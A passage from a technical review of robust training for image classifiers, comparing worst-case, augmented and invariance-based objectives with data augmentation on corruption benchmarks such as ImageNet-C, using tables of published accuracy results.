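The last row resembles the 2018 result, in which networks did well on eight versions of the images and were close to chance on the omitted noise. A switching network would also need very few altered images, with no one-sixth threshold, because its rule for altered images depends only on those images. This fits the experiment in which Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise with motion blur and found that very few images with impulse noise were enough. They expected that result because networks can often memorise rare examples.

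Both results fit the idea of separate rules but don't establish it, because a network with one rule that handles both corruptions could behave the same way. No one seems to have tested the idea directly. Real networks share most of their weights between ordinary and altered images, so complete separation is unlikely. Li and colleagues' network also became more robust to corruption even though they tested it with only the normalisation layers for ordinary images.

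If networks do switch rules, there is a good case for changing the objective. Suppose training also requires the network to give the same answer for an image before and after its texture is replaced. The network cannot recover the original texture from the altered version, so it can agree in every case only by ignoring texture in both. It then scores 90% in all three columns of the table, including on corruptions that it cannot detect. Adding more altered images to the training data would not have achieved this, because the switching rule does better than the shape rule on any mixture of original and altered images. The benefit still depends on the new corruption affecting the same cue that was altered in training.

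### Average, augmented and worst-case risk

Risk is the loss that a classifier can expect on images it might meet. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the main versions in a common notation:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\\[4pt]
\text{augmented:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\Big]\\[4pt]
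\text{worst-case:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

All three average over images, but one leaves each image unchanged, one applies a random change δ drawn from a distribution r, and one applies the most harmful change in a set Δ. Adversarial training tries to minimise the last of these averages.

In the two-cue example, the permitted change is a new texture, and the loss counts errors. For the augmented risk, half the images get a random texture.

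| Risk | Always follow texture | Always follow shape |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2% | 10% |
| Augmented | 26% | 10% |
| Worst-case | 100% | 10% |

Average risk is lower for the texture rule, while the other two risks are lower for the shape rule. The texture rule has a worst-case risk of 100% because the adversary can always replace a cat's coat with a dog's.

Robey and colleagues also propose a risk between the augmented and worst-case versions. It excludes the most harmful changes, up to a chosen share ρ of all the changes r can produce. If ρ is 5%, the loss for an image is the lowest level that no more than 5% of the changes exceed. They reason that a few rare changes cause much of the drop in accuracy in adversarial training.

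### Noise as a penalty on steepness

Changing the images and changing the objective can amount to the same thing. The classic case is Gaussian noise. Bishop proved in 1995 that training with a little noise on the inputs is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, give a short derivation. Take a network with a single output f(x), half the squared error as its loss, and noise ε with standard deviation σ on every pixel. For small noise, the output is approximately

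$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x)+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{\top}H\,\varepsilon$$

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, which records how fast the output changes with each pixel, and H contains the second derivatives. Substituting this into the loss and averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\tfrac12\big(f(x+\varepsilon)-y\big)^2\Big]\approx\tfrac12\big(f(x)-y\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\nabla^2 f(x)$$

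where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives along each pixel. Once the network fits its training labels, f(x) − y is close to zero and the last term vanishes. What remains is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on steepness. Someone who trained on clean images with that penalty would be minimising nearly the same quantity as someone who trained on noisy images without it.

The penalty discourages the network from using faint patterns. Suppose the output should rise from 0 to 1 when a certain pattern appears. If the pattern changes an input by 1, a slope of 1 is enough, and noise with σ = 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.005. If it changes the input by only 0.1, the slope has to be 10 and the penalty is 0.5, which equals the loss from missing the pattern and outputting 0. This agrees with the finding that noise training makes networks depend less on fine, low-energy detail.

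Researchers have used the equivalence in both directions. *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020) trains a network with a gradient penalty so that it behaves as if it had noise added. *Tied-Augment* (2023) adds a term to the objective that penalises any difference between a network's features for a clean image and for its noisy copy. For small Gaussian noise, this term also reduces to a chosen weight times σ² times the squared size of a gradient.

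The equivalence holds only for small noise, and Rusak and colleagues' best σ, about 0.5, is far too large for the approximation. They also used cross-entropy, for which the penalty has a different form. The derivation therefore cannot explain the size of their gains.

Worst-case objectives can also be described in terms of data. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) rewrites worst-case risk as the average risk on a distribution that supplies the most harmful version of each image. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a related result for training data from several sources. Under mild conditions, the network that minimises the largest error across the sources is also a stationary point of some weighted average of their errors, meaning that no small change to the network's parameters would improve that average to first order.

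Data fixes and objective fixes still differ in practice, because nobody can prepare the harmful images or the right weighting before training starts. The distinction is useful for describing what someone has to do, but the network sometimes ends up minimising the same thing either way.

### Someone has to choose what may vary

The main objection is that robust objectives still have the problem of listing corruptions, because each depends on a choice of which changes should leave the label unchanged. That choice is the set Δ in worst-case risk and the distribution r in augmented risk. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss* points out that worst-case training over a family of image transformations assumes that someone can list those transformations.

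The result of robust training depends on which cues the adversary may change. If the adversary in the two-cue example may change shape instead of texture, the worst-case error is 100% for the shape rule and 2% for the texture rule, so robust training produces a classifier that follows texture. That might be the right outcome for satellite pictures of farmland. If the adversary may change both cues, neither rule is useful. Ilyas and colleagues similarly describe robust training as a way to impose a prior, or advance assumption, on the features a network may use.

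Training a network to ignore the wrong set of perturbations can also do harm. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) examined networks trained to ignore every perturbation below a certain size. Some changes within that limit alter what the picture shows, and these networks were more likely than ordinary ones to miss those changes.

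Some objectives appear to work without a list of expected corruptions. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argue that cross-entropy gives a network no reason to use more cues once it has enough to predict the label. Their network keeps all the information in the image and divides it into class scores and a remainder. Their loss penalises any information about the class in the remainder, which pushes every predictive cue into the scores. On digits whose background texture revealed the class in training but was random in the test, the new loss lowered the error from 73.7% to 60.0% with the same architecture. They also prove that the scores keep all the information about the class when the images change, provided that the change does not make the remainder more informative and that the two parts never reveal more together than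 separately. These assumptions still limit how the images may change, but they are much more general than a list of corruptions.

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the list with information about where the images came from. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% do in another's, the link between cows and grass is evidently unstable. They train the model to find features for which the same final classifier is best for every source. Machine learning researchers usually shuffle the sources together, and the method cannot work once they have done so.

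Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can make up for that missing information without further assumptions. Their example uses images of digits whose shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and whose colour agrees 85% of the time. Two different worlds could have produced these images:

- Shape is the stable cue, at 75% in both sources, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
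- Colour is the stable cue, at 85% in both sources, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

After pooling, the two worlds look identical. Both cues are right in 63.75% of images, only colour in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. A method that uses only the pooled images and labels therefore cannot identify which cue will remain reliable. In the test below, the unstable cue agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

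| Training | Accuracy if shape is stable | Accuracy if colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on pooled images | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the sources | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, given the sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL appears to solve the problem if shape is the stable cue, because it has a built-in tendency to treat the cue that a classifier relies on after standard training as unstable. If texture is the stable cue, that tendency is wrong. Lin and colleagues extend the result to any such pooled data, showing that a different process could have generated the same images with different stable features.

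Robust objectives can still be useful, because an assumption such as "texture may change but shape may not" covers many corruptions that nobody has thought of. But the same assumption can be built into the training images, as it is in Stylized-ImageNet, so the impossibility of listing every corruption does not by itself favour changing the objective over changing the data. Experiments are needed to find out which works better. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* compares several ways of training a network with information about which parts of each image are relevant. The clearest gains came from an objective that uses this information to augment the images. Objectives that constrained which parts of the image the network's decision could depend on gave weaker and less consistent gains.

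## Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training is the best-known way to minimize worst-case error instead of average error. It needs no list of corruptions, only a limit on how much each image may change. It is not obvious whether this helps with fog or blur, because those corruptions change an image far more than the limit allows.

### An inner search and an outer update

Each training step has two parts. The inner search holds the weights fixed and finds the permitted change to each image that most increases the loss. The outer update then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them, as in standard training. The next batch needs a new search with the updated weights. Finding the exact worst change is impractical, so the search approximates it. Even the simplest version roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

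The limit ε on the perturbation usually takes one of two forms:

$$\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\varepsilon$$

Here δ_i is the change to one colour value of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first form limits the change to each value separately. If ε is 4/255, no value can move by more than four of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The second form limits the total size of the change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so an ε of 0.1 allows a change of 0.1 to a single value or about 0.002 to each of them. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a total size of about 5.5 on such a picture, 55 times that limit.

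### Losses on ImageNet-C

Rusak and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks from other teams on ImageNet-C. The table compares one of them, a ResNet-50, with a standard ResNet-50.

| Accuracy | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen corruptions | 39.2% | 29.1% |
| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% |
| Low contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% |
| Defocus blur | 38.7% | 21.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 20.5% |
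| Frosted-glass blur | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% |
| JPEG compression | 53.4% | 56.3% |

Fog and low contrast account for almost half of the overall loss. Without them, the averages are 38.7% and 32.5%. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 with an extra denoising layer showed the same pattern, falling from 45.0% to 35.0% overall and from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 resisted the changes it was trained for. Under perturbations of at most 0.001 per colour value, its accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 18.1% for the standard network. But it classified only 60.5% of unaltered images correctly, about 15 points fewer than the standard network. On corrupted images it kept 48% of its clean accuracy, while the standard network kept about 52%. Much of its lower accuracy on ImageNet-C therefore comes from being worse at classifying images in general.

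Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, reduced this problem by corrupting only clean images that both networks in a pair classified correctly. Adversarial training still lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 48.8% for ResNet-50 and from 58.3% to 38.8% for GoogLeNet, but it raised accuracy from 35.1% to 44.9% for AlexNet, so the effect also depends on the architecture.

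The size limit may explain why accuracy collapses on fog and low contrast. Suppose an object is 20/255 brighter than its background. A corruption that cuts the contrast to a tenth shrinks this difference to 2/255. With a limit of 4/255 per value, the inner search can erase or reverse a difference that small, so the network learns not to rely on it. The training that protects the network against tiny perturbations would then also make it miss faint objects.

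### Why errors in noise imply nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give a theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to help with at least one corruption, Gaussian noise. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can push an image across it. That part follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ as the noise on each pixel, however many pixels there are. If the noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is therefore

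$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve to its left. For an error rate of 1%, this point is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is then only 0.23 away, although a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.5 away. Random noise rarely points at the boundary, while an adversary can choose the direction that does.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, but for several networks, the nearest errors that Ford and colleagues could find were about as far away as the formula predicts. They also apply a theorem showing that, for a boundary of any shape, if noise causes errors at rate μ, at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Making noisy images robust to perturbations larger than that distance therefore requires reducing the error rate in noise.

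The theorem covers Gaussian noise but not fog or blur. It also applies to perturbations of noisy images rather than clean ones. One adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits resisted small perturbations of clean images but was less accurate than a standard network on noisy images (78.2% versus 96.9%).

Ford and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 corruptions to compare adversarial training with training on Gaussian noise. The overall figures exclude Gaussian noise but include three related types of noise.

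| Accuracy | Standard training | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training and noise training had almost the same average accuracy, so the worst-case objective had no overall advantage over adding noise. Adversarial training did better on blur and low contrast, and noise training did better on noise. Both did much worse than standard training on fog and low contrast, as in the ImageNet results. The results of noise training depended heavily on the noise level. With σ up to 0.4, average accuracy was 74.7%, below that of the standard network.

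### Smaller perturbations

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) offers an explanation for why adversarial training helped on CIFAR-10 and hurt on ImageNet. Earlier studies used robust networks that had already been trained, without adjusting the limit on perturbation size. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, the paper's ResNet-18 scored 73.8% on corrupted images, slightly below the 74.5% from standard training. At 1/255, it scored 82.7%. A larger limit gives more protection against adversarial perturbations but lowers accuracy on clean images, and therefore on corrupted ones too.

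They then tuned each method separately on CIFAR-10 and on 100 ImageNet classes. They chose the settings using the test corruptions, but a separate set of corruptions led to the same results.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, limit on each value | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
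| Adversarial, limit on total size | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

Choosing a small limit on the perturbation avoids the damage that Rusak and colleagues found, but it gains less than one point on ImageNet pictures. Training with Gaussian noise on half the images gained 7.7 points there but lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. The corruption scores overstate the benefit of noise training because the test includes Gaussian noise.

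The two noise results differ because of what Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. In an image with thousands of pixels, noise with a fixed σ nearly always has about the same total size, so training on it covers a thin shell around each image and leaves the inside of the shell unconstrained. A network trained on noise with σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss at almost exactly that level and a higher loss on cleaner images. Adversarial training avoids this because its search covers every change up to the limit. Leaving half the training images unaltered also avoids it and takes much less computation. This supports the earlier suggestion that unaltered images helped Rusak and colleagues get more out of noise than Ford and colleagues did.

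Kireev and colleagues also let the search alter the responses of hidden layers, in addition to the pixels. Used alone, this version scored 84.1% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 48.8% on corrupted ImageNet-100 images. Combined with data fixes, it raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 images from 52.3% to 54.8% for AugMix, which overlays altered copies of a picture, and from 53.7% to 54.3% for stylised images. Adding a worst-case objective to a data fix can therefore improve accuracy, though by less than the data fix improves on standard training.

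### Learning the worst noise

Rusak and colleagues combined noise with a worst-case search. In ordinary adversarial training, each image gets its own perturbation, which can contain elaborate patterns. In their adversarial noise training, a second network, the generator, learns one distribution of noise for all images:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]\qquad\text{with }\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon$$

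Training adjusts the classifier's weights θ to lower the loss and the generator's weights φ to raise it. The generator makes noise from random numbers alone, so it can't tailor the noise to a particular image. Its filters cover one pixel at a time, so the noise on each pixel is independent of the noise on neighbouring pixels. The generator has 983 weights, compared with about 25.6 million in ResNet-50.

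Training alternates between the two networks. Half the images in each batch stay clean, 30% get noise from the current generator, and 20% get noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stays robust to their noise. Without the earlier generators, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell by about two points. The team also regularly replaced the generator with a new one trained from scratch, because an old one could keep producing a kind of noise that the classifier had already learned to handle.

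The learned noise was much more harmful than Gaussian noise. A change of about 0.04 per colour value was typically enough to make a standard ResNet-50 fail, compared with 0.10 for Gaussian noise. Adversarial noise training raised these thresholds to about 0.25 for learned noise and 0.35 for Gaussian noise. Training on Gaussian noise with a fixed σ of 0.5 raised them only to 0.08 and 0.19. The worst-case objective was clearly better within the family of noises the generator could produce.

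A second version of the generator includes a 3×3 filter, so its noise can form small clumps that look a little like snow. The next table shows how both versions did on ImageNet-C. The figures for Gaussian noise with stylised images are averages of rounded scores.

| Training | All fifteen corruptions | Without the three noises |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Fixed Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 47.1% |
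| Adversarial noise, separate pixels | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial noise, 3×3 filter | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| Fixed Gaussian noise and stylised images | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| Adversarial noise, 3×3 filter, and stylised images | 52.6% | 50.6% |

The version with the 3×3 filter gained one point over fixed Gaussian noise on the full benchmark and nothing on the twelve other corruptions. It raised accuracy on snow from 35% to 39%, but small losses on other corruptions cancelled this gain. The version with separate pixels gained 0.6 points on the twelve corruptions. Adding stylised images raised accuracy on the same corruptions by more than three points with either kind of noise.

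In this experiment, most of the improvement came from adding noise and stylised images, and the changed objective added little to the gain from noise. A network trained on noise sampled at random from the learned distributions did almost as well as the full method, scoring 51.1% overall and 47.3% with the noises excluded. The kind of noise may therefore matter more than the continuing contest between the two networks.

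### Do adversarially trained networks prefer shape?

Several studies found that adversarial training makes networks rely less on texture, even though the objective has no term for shape. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested ResNet-18s on stylised pictures, counting only those whose originals the network had classified correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, the standard network scored 7% and the adversarially trained ones between 15% and 21%. A standard network deliberately left undertrained also scored 7%, so lower clean accuracy does not explain the advantage. Training with perturbations limited to 1/255 worked about as well as with a limit of 8/255. When Zhang and Zhu cut pictures into tiles and shuffled them, the adversarially trained networks usually lost more accuracy than the standard one.

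Zhang and Zhu also filtered pictures from a set of 257 object classes. With only the low frequencies left, the standard network classified 15.8% correctly and an adversarially trained one 71.1%. With only the high frequencies left, the figures were 16.5% and 3.6%. Adversarially trained networks evidently depend much more on broad patterns than on fine ones. This fits their losses under fog, which mostly changes the low frequencies. It may also explain their results on stylised pictures, even if they have no special ability to recognise shape.

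Chen and colleagues found that shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 70% for ResNet-50, from 25% to 66% for GoogLeNet and from 26% to 65% for AlexNet. ResNet-50's accuracy also rose on images with little or no texture, from 17% to 54% on images reduced to pure black and white and from 4% to 22% on silhouettes. Yet ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet became less robust to the ImageNet-C corruptions, so a preference for shape is not enough to protect a network against corruption.

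Twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s showed no significant shift towards shape on REFINED-BIAS, the newer test that presents each cue separately. The older cue-conflict score is a ratio, so it can rise without any better recognition of shape. Kim and colleagues saw this when they stored networks' weights with less and less precision. Accuracy and sensitivity to both cues fell, but shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose.

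The ratio can't be the whole explanation, though, because the number of shape answers also more than doubled. Each network that Chen and colleagues tested named either the shape or the texture on between 669 and 877 of the 1,200 cue-conflict images. The standard ResNet-50 therefore gave at most 195 shape answers (22.2% of 877), and the adversarially trained one gave at least 470 (70.4% of 669).

Differences between the images probably explain some of the disagreement. The shape images in REFINED-BIAS are thin white contours on black, and adversarially trained networks make little use of such fine detail. Silhouettes and black-and-white pictures have large solid areas, which should suit these networks better. The tests also measure different things. A network that is little affected by the fine texture in a cue-conflict image can classify the image by its shape without being any better at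 recognising that shape alone. The results are consistent with each other if adversarial training mainly weakens the use of fine texture and does not improve the recognition of contours in general.

### Larger networks

Recent adversarially trained networks are much more accurate on clean images than the ResNet-50 that did badly on ImageNet-C. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined four of them in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The best, a Swin-L transformer with 197 million weights, correctly classified 79.7% of clean images and 62.3% under adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255. If low clean accuracy caused much of the ResNet-50's poor result, networks like this one should lose less accuracy on corrupted images, but confirming this would require a comparison with standard networks of the same design.

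Reznik and colleagues tested whether such networks classify unusual images as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each classified differently by a pair of robust networks drawn from a set of four, then asked 60 people to choose between the pair's two classes. Each network matched people's answers on about half of the pictures for which it was in the pair. The average had to be 50%, because every answer matches exactly one network in the pair. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

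Tests on 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures are more informative. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks that best resisted adversarial perturbations did not match people significantly better than the others. Reznik and colleagues attribute the gap between networks and people to the limit on perturbation size, since adversarial training controls a network's answers only in a small region around each training image and does not directly constrain them elsewhere. Most corrupted photographs also fall outside that region.

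## Objectives that ask for agreement, invariance or different targets

Other objectives cover larger changes to an image than adversarial training does. Some require a network to give the same answer for heavily altered copies of a picture, and others require it to find cues that work equally well in photographs from several sources. Some methods also give the network training targets besides class labels. A comparison can isolate the effect of the objective only if the networks train on the same images, and in many of these comparisons they don't.

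### AugMix and its agreement loss

AugMix changes both the images and the objective. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted very varied training images, but long chains of alterations soon make a picture unrealistic. They therefore overlay several short chains:

1. Apply one to three random operations to the photograph, such as a rotation, a sideways shift or a reduction in the number of shades.
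2. Do this three times, starting from the original each time, and average the results with random weights.
3. Blend that average with the original photograph, again with a random weight.

In symbols, the new picture is

$$\tilde x=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x)$$

where c_i is a chain of operations, the weights w_i sum to one, and m lies between 0 and 1. The team left out noise, blur and changes to contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, because these overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

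The objective uses two such pictures for every photograph. The network produces class probabilities p for the original and p₁ and p₂ for the altered copies, and training minimises

$$\ell(p,y)+\lambda\cdot\tfrac13\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|\,M)\Big],\qquad M=\tfrac13(p+p_1+p_2)$$

Here KL(p‖M) is the sum over classes of p_k log(p_k/M_k), which is zero when p and M are identical. The term multiplied by λ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of disagreement. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the right one a probability of 0.9 for the photograph, 0.9 for one copy and 0.3 for the other. The divergence is then about 0.19. A network could reduce it to zero by giving every picture the same probabilities, but the cross-entropy loss on the original photograph prevents that.

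Hendrycks and colleagues tested the ingredients separately on a wide ResNet. The table gives error rates on corrupted pictures.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with agreement loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains, with agreement loss | 11.2% | 35.9% |

The mixed images alone account for 13.8 of the 15.7 points gained on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 of the 17.4 on CIFAR-100. The agreement loss adds the other 1.9 and 3.9 points. The type of augmentation is the same with and without this loss, so the comparison tests the objective fairly directly. But the agreement loss also uses three versions of each picture at every step, so some of its benefit may come from the extra altered pictures.

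An agreement loss should also discourage a network from using one rule for ordinary images and another for altered ones. If networks often did this, the loss might have helped more than it did. But the loss is only a penalty, so it doesn't force complete agreement.

On ImageNet, random chains without mixing or the agreement loss lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 76.1. (The team trained this baseline itself, and its 80.6 is worse than the usual 76.7.) The full method lowered the corruption error to 68.4 and also reduced the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The largest improvements were on low contrast, from 79 to 58, and motion blur, from 84 to 66. The motion blur result fits Mintun and colleagues' observation that overlaid, shifted copies of a picture look blurred. Adding stylised images lowered the corruption error further, to 64.9 in the results table but 64.1 in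 the text, and raised the clean error to 25.2%.

### Learning features without labels

Self-supervised objectives train a network without class labels. Hermann and colleagues compared four of them with supervised training. One trains the network to predict which way up a rotated picture is. Two others, Exemplar and SimCLR, train it to produce similar features for altered copies of the same picture and different features for different pictures. The fourth, BigBiGAN, trains an image generator together with a network that maps pictures back to the generator's input.

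The team then froze the convolutional layers of each network, trained a new classifier on labelled ImageNet pictures, and tested it on the cue-conflict images. These are the results for ResNet-50.

| Objective | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% | 75.8% |
| Rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| Exemplar | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% | 41.8% |
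| BigBiGAN | 17.7% | 37.7% | 31.9% | 55.4% |
| SimCLR | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% | 69.2% |
| Labels, with SimCLR's augmentation | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% | 76.3% |

Shape bias was 15 points higher with SimCLR than with standard training on labels, but SimCLR also used different training settings and strong cropping, colour distortion and blur. When the team trained with labels using the same augmentation and settings, shape bias rose by 18.5 points to 40.4%. Replacing the label objective with SimCLR's lowered it by 3.4 points. Some of the 18.5-point gain may come from longer training, which also raised shape bias in the team's augmentation experiments.

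Only SimCLR has a matched comparison. Rotation raised shape bias by 10 points in ResNet-50 and by 17 in AlexNet, but in ResNet-50 the number of shape answers barely changed, and the network mainly became worse at naming textures. The experiment measures preference for shape over texture, not accuracy on corrupted images, so it cannot show whether any of these objectives makes a network more robust.

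### Invariant risk minimisation

Agreement losses compare copies of one picture. Other objectives compare whole sets of pictures, such as photographs from different countries or scans from different hospitals. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues look for features for which the same final classifier is best in every set. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the formal definition. If R^e is the average loss in source e, Φ turns a picture into features, and w is the classifier that uses them, the problem is

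$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every }e$$

The constraint excludes cues whose reliability varies between sources. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 80% of images from one source and 90% from another. A classifier that uses only colour minimises cross-entropy by giving it a weight of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first source and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. No single weight is best in both, so colour violates the constraint. If shape agrees with the label in 75% of images from each source, its best weight is log 3 = 1.10 in both, so it satisfies the constraint even though it is less accurate than colour.

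The constraint can detect only changes in a feature's reliability between sources. If every source consists of clear photographs in which fur identifies cats equally well, texture also satisfies the constraint, and the objective does not discourage the network from using it.

### Worst-group training

Another approach is to minimise the loss on whichever group of images the network handles worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) starts from a general worst case over many possible test distributions. Allowing every distribution near the training data can produce overly pessimistic networks, because the worst of those distributions may be implausible. The paper therefore allows only mixtures of known groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can never exceed the largest one, and the problem becomes

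$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

where P_g is the distribution of images in group g.

In the earlier example with two cues, texture indicated the correct class in 98% of training images and shape did in 90%. If the images with misleading textures form their own group, a classifier that always follows texture is wrong on only 2% of all images but on 100% of that group. One that always follows shape is wrong on 10% of each group, so worst-group training favors it. This method leaves the images unchanged, but someone has to know that texture is the problem and group the images accordingly.

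A further difficulty is that large networks can fit nearly all their training images, including those in the smallest group, so every group's training loss can approach zero while the network still does badly on new images from the worst group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* finds that strong regularisation is necessary to prevent this. Mislabelled images are also a problem, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. If one group contains many wrong labels, its loss stays high and training may push the network to memorise those labels.

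### A controlled comparison of objectives

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) tested nine training methods under the same conditions on seven image collections, each divided into several sources. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. They trained on all the sources but one and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each source.

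Every method used the same networks and the same basic augmentation, which included cropping, mirroring and colour changes for all but the digit images. The team tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They chose which settings to keep by measuring accuracy on images held back from the training sources, except in the last column of the table, where they used images from the test source.

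| Training | Coloured digits | PACS | DomainNet | All seven | All seven, tuned on the test source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 52.0% | 85.7% | 41.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 51.8% | 84.4% | 35.7% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Worst-group training | 52.0% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 86.0% | 41.8% | 67.2% | 69.1% |

CORAL, which matches the averages and correlations of features across sources, had the best overall score but beat average-error training by only 0.2 points. No method beat average-error training by more than one point overall, however the team chose the settings. Invariant risk minimisation and worst-group training had lower averages mostly because of DomainNet, and they scored close to average-error training on the other collections.

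On several of these collections, average-error training also beat the best results earlier papers had reported for specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that their larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, and acknowledge that other methods might benefit from the same improvements. Their study is good evidence that many earlier gains came from weak baselines, but it doesn't rule out that some objective could help.

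On the coloured digits, the advantage of invariant risk minimisation depended on tuning. Colour predicts the label in the training sources but is unreliable in the test source. When settings were chosen using the test source, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and average-error training 58.5%. When they were chosen using only the training sources, both scored about 52%. Ordinary validation favours settings that make good use of colour, because colour predicts the label well in those sources. The objective had an advantage only when images showing what would change were already available for tuning.

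The study didn't test noise, blur or weather. For worst-group training, it grouped images by source rather than by whether their cues matched or conflicted, so it also didn't test a grouping that would directly penalise reliance on texture.

### Later results with several sources

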